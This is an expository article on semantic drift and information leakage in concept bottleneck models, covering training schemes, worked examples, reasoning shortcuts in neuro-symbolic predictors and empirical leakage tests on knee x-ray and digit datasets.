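# Semantic drift of interpretable bottleneck variables under end-to-end training

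## Named bottleneck variables and what it means for them to drift

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes each prediction in two steps. It first turns its input into a short list of numbers, one for each property that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur present". It then computes its answer from those numbers alone. The numbers are called bottleneck variables, and they are appealing because a person can inspect and correct them. Doing so relies on the number named "bone spur present" actually representing whether a bone spur is present. Semantic drift occurs when the information a variable carries, or the way the model uses it, no longer matches the meaning people gave it. The concern is greatest when engineers train the model end to end, adjusting both steps together to make the final answer accurate.

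### A knee x-ray and ten clinical concepts

The standard example comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020). *Concept Bottleneck Models* uses 36,369 knee observations of 4,172 patients to build a model that grades the severity of arthritis. The data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The model's ten concepts are signs that radiologists look for when they grade knee images: bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone), each on the femur and on the tibia, and narrowing of the joint space, all scored separately for the inner and outer sides of the knee.

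The model consists of a concept encoder g, which maps the image x to ten numbers, ĉ = g(x), and a task predictor f, which maps those numbers to a grade. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the grade only through the ten numbers. Almost any neural network can be given this structure. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one unit per concept, then add a training penalty for the difference between each unit's value and its concept label, the value a human annotator assigned to that concept for that image.

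The labels pin down what each variable is supposed to mean, and they are less solid than the names suggest. A single radiologist scored most of the ten concepts. For patients who never reached grade 2 in either knee, nobody scored bone spurs or sclerosis at all, and the researchers filled in zeros, so a zero can mean "absent" or "not examined". (This is also why the model's grade runs from 0 to 3 when the clinical scale runs from 0 to 4. With the zeros filled in, the concepts could not separate most knees in the two lowest grades, and Koh and colleagues merged them.)

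Concept accuracy measures how often a bottleneck variable, read as a prediction, agrees with its concept label on images held out from training. For graded concepts like these, the usual measure is the size of the error. Koh and colleagues treat it as an estimate of how well the variables align with the true concepts, but warn that an encoder that relies on a coincidence in the training images will still score well if the held-out images share it.

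Bottleneck variables can be soft or hard. A soft variable is a real number, typically a probability between 0 and 1, while a hard variable is rounded to a fixed value such as 0 or 1. A soft variable can therefore carry more information than whether the concept is present. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a variable for "this digit is a 4", whose value depends on how far the image lies from the encoder's boundary between fours and everything else. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.3 both round to "no", but they correspond to different distances from that boundary, and a task predictor that receives the unrounded number can use the difference. The same is true when an encoder passes on logits, the unbounded scores from which a model computes probabilities, as some do.

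### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example consists of an image x, its concept labels c and its true grade y. The concept loss L_C measures the error between the encoder's outputs and the concept labels, and the task loss L_Y measures the error between the predicted grade and the true one. Koh and colleagues describe three ways of using these losses, with each loss summed over the training examples.

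| Scheme | What training minimises for the encoder g | What training minimises for the task predictor f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c), after which g stays frozen | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

Under independent training, the task predictor learns from the annotators' concept labels and receives the encoder's imperfect outputs only once the model is in use. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) identify this mismatch as the scheme's main drawback and a close fit between variables and human meanings as its main benefit. Sequential training removes the mismatch because the predictor learns from the encoder's outputs and can compensate for their systematic errors. In both schemes, the encoder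 learns only from the concept labels, not from the grade.

In joint training, errors in the grade also pass back through f and adjust g. Suppose a small shift in the "bone spur" variable would improve the predicted grades but move the variable away from the radiologist's labels. The shift lowers the first term of the sum and raises the second, and training will make the shift whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. The concept supervision weight, λ, sets that penalty. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels stop mattering, and the result is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle. As λ grows, fitting the concept labels takes priority and the task predictor is fitted to whatever the encoder then outputs, so Koh and colleagues treat sequential training as the limit at infinity. They used λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for identifying birds from photographs. The two values are hard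 to compare because the effect of λ depends on how each loss is scaled.

Koh and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage of joint training, which lets the model refine its own version of the concepts to predict better. But Zhang and colleagues write that, under the same scheme, the learned concepts "can drift from their intended meanings".

### Interventions

Since every prediction passes through the named variables, a person can overwrite one and see how the prediction changes. This is called an intervention. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can set that variable to "absent", and f computes a new grade from the edited list. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define an intervention on any set S of concepts as setting each variable in S to its true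 label, keeping the encoder's values for the rest, and running f again. An intervention is full when S contains every named concept and partial otherwise. They argue that partial interventions are the realistic case because a model may have hundreds of concepts and no user will check them all.

An intervention changes a value inside the model, not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Producing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis, but correcting a model's mistaken value for "swelling" could still improve its predicted grade. Someone also has to decide which numbers stand for "yes" and "no". If the task predictor takes logits, 0 does not mean "no", because a logit of 0 corresponds to even odds. For the bird model, Koh and colleagues therefore used the 5th percentile of each variable's training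 values for "no" and the 95th for "yes". So intervening requires an assumption about the variable's scale, in addition to the assumption that it has its expected meaning.

### Three forms of drift

A bottleneck variable can part from its name in at least three ways, and they call for different tests.

The most studied form of drift is leakage, in which the variable contains information beyond what its concept label contains. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found a clear case in the knee x-rays, reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained models with a single bottleneck variable, tied to one clinical concept at a time. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the radiologist's actual label had a typical error of 0.80 on the four-level grade, while a predictor given the jointly trained variable for that concept had an error of 0.44. A variable that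 contains only the concept should not predict the grade better than the concept's actual label does, so this one must have contained more information about the grade.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the current formal version in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C₁ be the label of one concept, Ĉ₁ the variable named after it, C₂ the label of another concept, and Y the task label. Task leakage means that I(Ĉ₁; Y) is greater than I(C₁; Y), so the variable carries more information about the task label than the concept label does. Leakage between concepts means that I(Ĉ₁; C₂) is greater than I(C₁; C₂), as when a "bone spur" variable carries more information about joint space narrowing than the bone spur label does. A model with either kind of leakage is not necessarily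 bad. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that named concepts rarely cover everything a task requires, and that when they don't, some leakage is benign and may be needed for accuracy.

A variable may also track something that usually coincides with the named property instead of the property itself. The bird model has a variable for leg colour, but when Margeloiu and colleagues computed saliency maps for it, which show the pixels that most affect a given output, the leg did not stand out. The variable could still agree with its labels, probably because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts the recorded leg colour. Margeloiu and colleagues allow that saliency methods may suit these models poorly, so the example illustrates this form of drift but does not prove it. They also saw the same thing in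 an independently trained model, whose encoder never received the species loss. If the maps are right, joint training cannot be the only cause.

Leakage measures can miss this form entirely. A "leg colour" variable computed from plumage might carry exactly as much information about the species as the true label does, in which case neither inequality would hold.

When training uses no concept labels, a variable's content can differ much more from its name. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model with a built-in rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The model learns only from correct decisions to stop or go. Nothing in this training makes a variable match the name people gave it, so one named "red_light" can switch on for pedestrians as well as for red lights, and every decision will still be correct. If the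 car then stopped for a pedestrian, the system would give as its reason a red light that was not there.

In the remaining form of drift the variables may be entirely accurate, and the departure lies in the task predictor, which uses them differently from what their names would lead a person to expect. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, supply an example that needs only slight adapting. A model sees two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. Let its two variables be "first digit is odd" and "second digit is odd", each 1 or 0 and each always correct. A person would expect the predictor to answer "odd" when exactly one of them is 1. But suppose the training pairs never include an even digit followed by an odd one. Subtracting the second variable from the first then gives the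 right answer every time: 0 for two even digits, 0 for two odd digits, 1 for odd followed by even. On the missing combination it gives −1, and the model errs. No check of the variables against their labels would have found anything wrong. (In the original example the intended concepts are the digits' numerical values, so reducing them to odd and even is already a departure on the encoder's side, and the two faults occur together.)

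The literature does not separate these forms in quite this way. Zhang and colleagues use drift and leakage as names for one phenomenon. Verghese and colleagues define leakage as extra information but also describe it as a mismatch between how a model and an expert use a concept, which covers part of what the digit example shows. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list leakage separately from limited semantic understanding, their heading for saliency results like the one on leg colour. Separating the forms is useful mainly because a model can pass a test for one and fail a test for another.

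All three are distinct from concept drift, an older machine learning term for a change in the data. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), it occurs when the joint probability of inputs and labels changes over time. For example, a hospital might buy a new x-ray machine, or its radiologists might begin to grade more strictly. Concept drift can happen without any change to the model. In semantic drift, training changes what a variable encodes, even if the data stay the same. Concept drift can also expose semantic drift. If leg colour and plumage no longer coincide in new data, a leg-colour variable that was tracking plumage all along will start to look wrong.

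### Finished models and words that move

"Drift" suggests movement from a starting point, but the evidence on bottleneck variables rarely shows such movement. Koh and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues compare finished models with concept labels, which measures how closely each variable matches its name at the end of training. This comparison cannot show whether a mismatched variable matched its name earlier in training or never did. Under joint training from the first step, the variable named "bone spur present" may never have represented bone spurs.

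Studies of language have an advantage because they begin with words that already have meanings. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) started with two translation models that had already learned to work through English. They trained the models further on the final German output alone and compared the intermediate English with reference sentences as training went on.

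Messages of this kind raise the same question as bottleneck variables, because people read them by their ordinary meaning while training rewards only the final output. The chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, raises it too. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that rewarding correct final answers alone puts no upper limit on how far such text can depart from human language. In one of their examples, a model's reasoning confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

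## Why the training objective allows drift

Neither the concept loss nor the task loss in joint training directly measures whether a variable carries extra information. Extra information raises the concept loss, but this increase can be tiny compared with the reduction in task loss.

### A worked example with two coins

In an invented example, each input contains two independent fair coin flips. One sets the concept c, which annotators label. The other sets a bit h, which is visible in the input but unlabeled. The task label y equals h. The model has a single bottleneck variable, named after c and trained to output the probability that c = 1. The concept loss and the task loss are both cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 when the model is fully confident in the right answer and ln 2, or 0.693, when it guesses evenly.

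A pure variable outputs 1 when c = 1 and 0 when c = 0, so its concept loss is 0. Since c contains no information about h, the task predictor can do no better than chance, and the task loss is 0.693.

A leaky variable outputs these values instead:

| | h = 1 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| c = 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Rounded to the nearest whole number, the leaky variable always equals c, so its concept accuracy is 100%. Its mean concept loss is the average of −ln 0.99 and −ln 0.90, which is 0.058. But the task predictor can now recover h by outputting 1 whenever the variable is within 0.05 of either end of the scale. A flexible enough predictor can bring the task loss arbitrarily close to 0.

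The joint loss is 0.693 for the pure variable and about 0.058λ for the leaky one, so minimizing the joint loss selects the leaky variable for any λ below about 12.

Raising λ does not rule out leakage, because the leaky values can move closer to 0 and 1. With 0.999 and 0.99 in place of 0.99 and 0.90 (and 0.001 and 0.01 at the other end), the concept loss falls to 0.0055 and the threshold rises to about 125. In this idealised case, for any finite λ, there is a pair of values close enough to 0 or 1 for leakage to reduce the total loss.

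This argument assumes that the task predictor can distinguish 0.999 from 0.99, or any closer pair of probabilities, without error. Adding random noise to the probability means the predictor can reliably distinguish only values that are far enough apart. The concept loss from keeping them apart then cannot fall below some minimum, and a large enough λ makes this loss outweigh the gain.

Noise works less well on logits than on probabilities. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to logits of 2.2 and 4.6, a gap of 2.4. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to logits of 4.6 and 6.9, a gap of 2.3, but the concept loss is ten times smaller. An encoder can therefore keep two values distinguishable under noise of a fixed size, while lowering the concept loss, by moving both logits further from zero. This fits a finding in Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), *Leakage and Interpretability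 in Concept-Based Models*, that raising λ reduces leakage less when the variables are logits than when they are probabilities.

Rounding removes the hidden bit, since 0.99 and 0.90 both become 1. A single hard variable could carry h only by sometimes being wrong about c, and those errors would show up in concept accuracy. This protection may be weaker in practice, since *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that binary variables leak too, though less. This could happen because, when an encoder errs on unclear images, the direction of its errors can depend on the task label.

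*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same tradeoff in an animal classifier. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so labels for "fur" and "tail" cannot distinguish them. But the encoder can output a slightly higher probability for fur than for tail when the image shows a cat, and the reverse when it shows a dog.

Sequential training removes this incentive because the encoder never receives the task loss. In the coin example, it would produce the pure variable. However, the outputs of real encoders fall short of certainty, and the size of the gap can happen to depend on h. A predictor trained on these outputs will use any such pattern, which is why Havasi and colleagues list both sequential and joint training as sources of leakage.

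### Sufficient variables and minimal variables

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) gives a more general account. It separates two properties that people tend to conflate when they use the word "bottleneck". A variable is sufficient for its concept if it retains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it also retains nothing else. Concept supervision requires only sufficiency. In the worst case, a variable could encode the entire input and still meet this requirement, as long as the concept could be recovered from the variable.

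Their condition for minimality is I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0, where Z_j is the variable, X is the input, C_j is the concept label and the vertical bar means "given". Once the label is known, the variable adds no information about the input. For example, all knees labelled "bone spur present" must get the same value or, if the encoder is random, values drawn from the same distribution. In the coin example, the pure variable meets the condition. For the leaky variable, I(Z_j; X | C_j) is ln 2, or one bit, because the variable determines h exactly among inputs with c = 1.

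How strongly the concept loss penalises leakage depends on how the model predicts the concept from the variable. In the coin example, the variable is itself the probability, so any departure from 0 or 1 increases the concept loss. Almudévar and colleagues analyse a more general design, in which a small network called a concept head predicts the label from the variable. In this design, leakage can leave the concept loss unchanged. Suppose the variable takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, one for each combination of the two coins, and the head maps the first two to c = 0 and the last two to c = 1. Both losses can then reach 0, so no value of λ gives the pure variable a lower total loss.

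Almudévar and colleagues divide the extra information into two kinds. Some of it helps predict the task label, so keeping it can lower the task loss. The rest is irrelevant to the task, but training doesn't penalize keeping it. They found both kinds in trained models.

Minimality is a demanding standard, though. Suppose two knees are both labeled "bone spur present", and a well-calibrated encoder outputs 0.99 for a sharp x-ray of one and 0.6 for a blurred x-ray of the other. The variable fails the condition because it carries information about image quality. Few people would say the variable's meaning had changed, and a radiologist might find the extra information useful. So a variable that fails the condition contains information beyond its label, but that information could reflect ordinary uncertainty.

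### Incomplete concepts and weak task predictors

Leakage lowers the task loss only if the variables' proper contents leave room to reduce it. They may leave room for one reason in particular, which is that the list of concepts is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues express completeness as I(Y; X | C) = 0, meaning that the input contains no further information about the task label once all the concept labels are given. When the input determines the concept labels and the task predictor is flexible, leakage can reduce the task loss by at most I(Y; X | C). In the coin example, this maximum is ln 2, the pure variable's entire task loss.

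Verghese and colleagues use a slightly different definition, calling a concept set incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the task label remains once the concepts are known. This includes uncertainty that the input cannot resolve. If two radiologists would give the same x-ray different grades, neither the concepts nor the x-ray fully determines the grade, and leaking more information from the x-ray would not help. Havasi and colleagues' quantity is therefore a better guide to the incentive for leakage.

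Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look under a microscope. But the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the biopsy contains any clue about spread, training can lead the model to encode it in the tumour grade variable. A clinician who corrects the grade would then also erase or alter the clue, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to grade.

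Espinosa Zarlenga, who holds that some leakage may be needed for accuracy, explains that concept lists are rarely complete because annotation is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. A classifier without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles, however good its other concepts are. Models that get their concepts from language models instead of annotators usually remain less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists are incomplete too. On this view, most concept bottleneck models rely on an unstated assumption that I(Y; X | C) is close to zero.

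Parisini and colleagues largely agree about the mechanism but conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model if nobody can supply the missing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions if its concept list is incomplete. That seems too strong for a model with hard, independently trained variables, because its predictions still follow from its concepts even if many of those predictions are wrong.

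Leakage can also pay when every relevant concept is present but the task predictor is too simple to combine them. Designers often choose a linear predictor, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results, because people can read the weights. Many tasks are not linear, however. In another invented example, the task is to say whether exactly one of two signs is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear predictor that receives the correct labels can do no better than guess. But it can succeed if the variables shift like this:

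| Signs present | First variable | Second variable | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| First only | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Second only | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The predictor now outputs "exactly one" whenever the sum is below 0.7. Every variable is still on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each variable depends on the other sign as well as its own, so part of the calculation that belonged in the task predictor has moved into the encoder.

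With this leak, the concept loss summed over the two variables averages 0.52, so the leak lowers the total loss only when λ is below about 1.3. Unlike in the coin example, the concept loss from the leak can't be made arbitrarily small, because a linear rule cannot separate the two answers until at least one value has moved by more than a third. Smaller shifts are enough when two concepts always occur together, as fur and tails do in the cat and dog example, because a linear predictor can subtract one variable from the other and give the difference a very large weight. Parisini and colleagues found in their experiments that strong concept supervision generally did not make up for a predictor that was too simple.

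An overly simple predictor and an incomplete set of concepts are hard to tell apart, since both lower the accuracy of a predictor trained on the annotators' labels. Parisini and colleagues suggest fitting increasingly flexible predictors to those labels. If accuracy recovers, the original predictor was too simple. If it stays low however flexible the predictor becomes, the concepts are probably incomplete.

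Havasi and colleagues identify another cause, in the encoder. Most encoders predict each concept separately, so they cannot represent that fur and scales never occur together. For an unclear image, such an encoder may give both a moderate probability. A task predictor that receives these probabilities can learn to interpret the pattern, whereas one that receives hard values may get an animal with both fur and scales, or with neither. Soft variables give higher accuracy than hard ones partly for this reason.

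### When different meanings give the same task loss

When a model is trained with concept labels, leakage is limited to what the labels leave unconstrained. Without labels, the task alone may not determine what each variable means, as in the driving model whose "red_light" variable switched on for pedestrians.

Researchers have studied this drift mostly in neuro-symbolic predictors, which combine a learned concept encoder with a logical rule written in advance. The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. The encoder assigns a value to each image, the rule adds the values, and training uses only the correct sums as labels. If the encoder receives both images at once, it can put the left digit in the variable named "right digit" and the right digit in the variable named "left digit". Every sum will still be correct and the task loss will be the same, so training does not favor the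 arrangement that matches the names.

A problem is non-identifiable when more than one solution fits the data, however much data there is. In their overview of the field, Marconato and colleagues prove that this happens, even with a correct rule, whenever the rule gives the same answer for two different sets of task-relevant concept values. If the encoder outputs the second set for inputs whose true concept values form the first, the rule still returns the same answers, so the loss doesn't change.

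They call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. The model predicts the right labels, but from concepts that do not have their intended meanings. Some shortcuts are cruder than swapping names. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with three images of digits, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. An encoder can always satisfy this requirement by labelling every image 0.

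The number of shortcuts can be counted. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, assume that each input determines its true concept values and that those values determine the task label. Let g be a combination of true concept values, α(g) the combination that the encoder outputs for it, and β the fixed rule. The number of encoders that fit every training label is then

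Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the data}.

The sum runs over every possible mapping α, and the expression in braces adds 1 for each mapping that always leads to the right label. One of these mappings is the intended one, which leaves every g unchanged. The others are shortcuts. (The formula counts only encoders that always output definite values. When there are at least two of those, infinitely many probabilistic mixtures of them fit equally well.)

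In one of the paper's examples, three concepts are each 0 or 1, and the task label indicates whether their sum is odd. There are eight combinations of concept values, four with an odd sum and four with an even sum. An unrestricted encoder can map each combination to any of the four with the same label. That gives 4⁸, or 65,536, encoders with perfect task accuracy, and only one of them has the intended meanings.

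The researchers also ran this task with all eight combinations in the training data. For each of three neuro-symbolic methods, they repeated training until they had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All 90 models had learned a shortcut, but none did when the researchers restricted the encoder so that each variable depended on only one of the true concepts. This restriction reduces the number of possible mappings. For example, if a single function has to process all three values one at a time, only the intended mapping is left, because flipping all three values would turn an odd sum into an even one.

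The problem does not depend on the particular training method. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) extends the problem to any loss that neither measures concept quality nor correlates with it. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules, which are changes to the concept values that leave the rules satisfied, such as swapping the two digits in a sum.

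Some tasks do determine the meanings of their variables. In digit addition, if the same encoder processes each digit separately and the training data contain every pair of digits, two images of a 3 must add up to 6, so the encoder has to assign 3 to each. The same argument fixes every other digit. Bortolotti and colleagues prove more generally that if a task has no shortcuts of the definite kind, and the model meets some further conditions, then every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended meanings. In their experiments on this addition task, most of the models learned the digits.

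Gaps in the training data can still let concepts change meaning without causing errors in the output. In another experiment from the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Even and odd digits could then exchange meanings without making any sum wrong.

A concept bottleneck model usually has to learn its task predictor as well, which makes the problem worse because the predictor can adapt to concepts that would give wrong answers under a fixed rule. For one small digit task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. They also have to relax what counts as the intended meaning, because a model trained without concept labels may learn the right concepts in a different order, or with 0 and 1 reversed. They don't count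 this as a mistake as long as the predictor allows for the change, but someone has to work out afterwards which variable is which.

These results show only what the task loss permits, so they don't predict what training will do. Marconato and colleagues say in their overview that a model can learn the intended concepts even when shortcuts exist. They add that shortcuts are common in the field's benchmarks, but that nobody has good figures for how often they occur in real applications.

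### What concept labels settle

Concept labels directly reduce the number of shortcuts. A second result in the 2023 paper gives the number of encoders that agree with a given set of labels. If annotators label every concept for every possible combination of concept values, only the intended encoder remains. Fewer labels constrain the encoder only on the combinations they cover.

In the three-concept task, the number of encoders with perfect task accuracy can fall slowly as labels are added. Each fully labelled combination removes one four-way choice, so 16 such encoders remain when six of the eight combinations are labelled, and four remain when seven are. This is a worst case because it lets the encoder treat each combination independently. A real network tends to treat similar inputs similarly, so labels will usually also constrain how it encodes unlabelled inputs, but the loss does not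 guarantee this for unlabelled combinations.

Most concept bottleneck models have concept labels for all of their training examples. If the concept loss has enough weight, two variables cannot swap meanings on those examples without a large penalty. The objective still allows two problems. The variables can leak information, as in the coin example, even when the labels cover every input and concept accuracy is perfect. The task predictor can also misuse correct concepts. If two concepts nearly always occur together in training, the task loss barely distinguishes a predictor that uses the right one from a predictor that uses the other.

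Bortolotti and colleagues tested the second kind on the digit task in which no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. They trained a concept bottleneck model with labels for every concept. Its predictions had an F1 score of 0.97 (1 is perfect) on new pairs of the kinds it had seen, but only 0.40 on the missing kind. The score on the missing kind rose to 0.97 only when they also trained the task predictor directly on the true concept values. Even then, the predictor averaged 0.69 when they tested it alone on the true concept values of the missing pairs, with wide variation between runs.

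## Tests for information a variable carries beyond its label

The training objective permits leakage, but only experiments can show whether trained models leak, and how much. The simplest experiment is to predict the task output twice, once from a bottleneck variable and once from the annotator's label for the same concept. If the variable gives better predictions, information about the task beyond the label has leaked into it.

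If a variable contains only its label, perhaps with some random errors, then any information it has about the task is also in the label, so the best predictor using the variable can't beat the best predictor using the label. (This follows from the data processing inequality, which says that if the variable Ĉ depends on the input only through the label C, then I(Ĉ; Y) ≤ I(C; Y), where Y is the task target.) The comparison is fair only if the predictor using the label makes full use of it. This is easy with a single concept, because the label takes only a few values and the predictor can minimise squared error by learning the average grade for each.

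### One clinical concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues made this comparison for each of the ten knee x-ray concepts, with λ = 1. The case described earlier was their concept 10. They also trained one-variable models sequentially and independently. The table gives the root mean square error in the predicted grade, averaged over five training runs.

| Source of the prediction | Concept 10 alone | Range over the ten single concepts | All ten concepts together |
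|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.75 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.79 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True labels | 0.80 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Under joint training, the error barely depends on which concept the variable is named after. It stays close to 0.42, the error of a model with all ten variables, even though some of the true labels predict the grade much better than others. The variable seems to have become mostly an estimate of the grade.

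The sequential models' variables matched or beat the true labels for all ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, with a standard deviation between runs below 0.01. The independent models' variables beat the true labels by 0.05 for one concept. Margeloiu and colleagues nevertheless regard both kinds of model as performing about as well as the true labels, because their encoders have no incentive to learn the grade. That is roughly right for concept 10.

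Some of this advantage could come from flaws in the labels. An encoder that learns from thousands of scores by the same radiologist may average out some of their slips, and it can output values between the steps of the scoring scale. Its variable would then carry information the label lacks, which is leakage by definition, but it might also describe the bone more accurately. The same doubt applies to other datasets. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, list noisy concept labels as a problem in six of the ten datasets that researchers most often use for these models, but they could not check the knee data for this problem.

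However, noisy labels cannot explain the joint result. The sequential encoder learned from the same labels and reached only 0.75 on concept 10. The further improvement to 0.44 appeared only when the encoder was also trained to reduce errors in predicting the grade.

The last column shows a limit of the test. With all ten concepts, the true labels give an error of 0.16 and the joint model gives 0.42, so the model no longer beats the labels. Its variables may still be leaking information, since the encoder also makes mistakes about the concepts, and these may raise the error more than the leaked information lowers it. So although beating the true labels is good evidence of leakage, we can conclude little from a failure to beat them.

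### Parity from two irrelevant concepts

Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that independent training might be the only scheme under which the variables work as intended. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that sequential training can leak badly. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 removed. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so every concept label in both the training and test data was "no". They trained an encoder on those labels, froze it, and trained a task predictor to tell from the encoder's two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The labels contain no information about this, so the predictor should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

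The encoder never received the parity labels, and its own training rewarded only the answer "no". Its soft variables still carry information about the image because each one reflects how far the image lies from the encoder's boundary between "yes" and "no". Training pushes every image to the "no" side, but to varying distances from the boundary. Images that look alike get similar probabilities and images that look different often get different ones, so the two probabilities act as rough coordinates for the image.

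Those coordinates happened to be useful for parity. Mahinpei and colleagues computed the first principal component of the images, which is the direction in which their pixel values vary most. Its correlation was −0.72 with the "is a 4" output and −0.67 with the "is a 5" output. A predictor using only this component could tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) give a simpler, two-dimensional example in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. Four clusters of points lie at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters, and the task labels, from the lowest cluster to the highest, are no, yes, no and yes. Knowing the concept doesn't help with the task, because the upper and lower pairs each contain one cluster with each label. But if the encoder's logit equals the height, the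 clusters get probabilities of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, so a predictor can tell them apart. In their experiment, a predictor that used the probabilities was right 86% of the time, and one that used rounded values was right 50% of the time. They also repeated the parity test, with 3 and 4 as the absent digits, and got 67% from probabilities and 50.5% from rounded values.

How much extra information the encoder's outputs carry depends on details of the encoder unrelated to the concepts. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, each input was a point on a plane and belonged to one of three concepts. The true concept labels predicted the task with 74.5% accuracy, while the outputs of a sequentially trained encoder predicted it with 95.9%. A network given the raw coordinates reached 99.3%. The encoder had only slightly distorted the plane. When the researchers made the encoder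 output probabilities instead of unbounded numbers, accuracy fell to 89.5%.

When a variable carries information beyond its label, it is risky to draw conclusions about the world from the model. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a variable named "increased tremors" that predicts Parkinson's disease well. The variable could predict well because it encodes something else in the recording, so its accuracy does not show that tremors are closely related to Parkinson's in the data.

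### A missing concept

Joint training also rewards this leakage, which is otherwise accidental. The effect is easiest to see when the task needs a concept that the model lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues generated examples from three numbers, each drawn independently and equally likely to be positive or negative. The model received seven features computed from these numbers. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them were. They then left out the third concept and jointly trained a model with only two variables.

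The true labels for the two remaining concepts settle the task half the time. If both numbers are positive the answer is yes, and if both are negative it is no. If they differ, the answer depends entirely on the third number, and a predictor can only guess. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues give the maximum as about 83%, but their own predictor, trained on the two true labels, reached 75%.)

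The main results use a different measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With the two true labels, half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases fall in the undecided group. Both cases in a pair are therefore undecided a quarter of the time, which makes their order a toss-up, and the pair is ordered correctly otherwise. This gives an AUC of 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, exactly what the predictor trained on the true labels scored. The joint model scored 0.999, so its two variables must together have carried the sign of the third number.

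To locate this information, the researchers measured how well each variable predicted each concept. The three concepts are independent, so a variable that contained only its own concept would predict the others with an AUC of about 0.5. Each of the two variables predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. They still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so an ordinary check against the labels would have found little wrong.

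Even when a joint model included all three concepts, each variable still carried information about the other concepts. Each predicted its own concept almost perfectly and each of the other two with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67.

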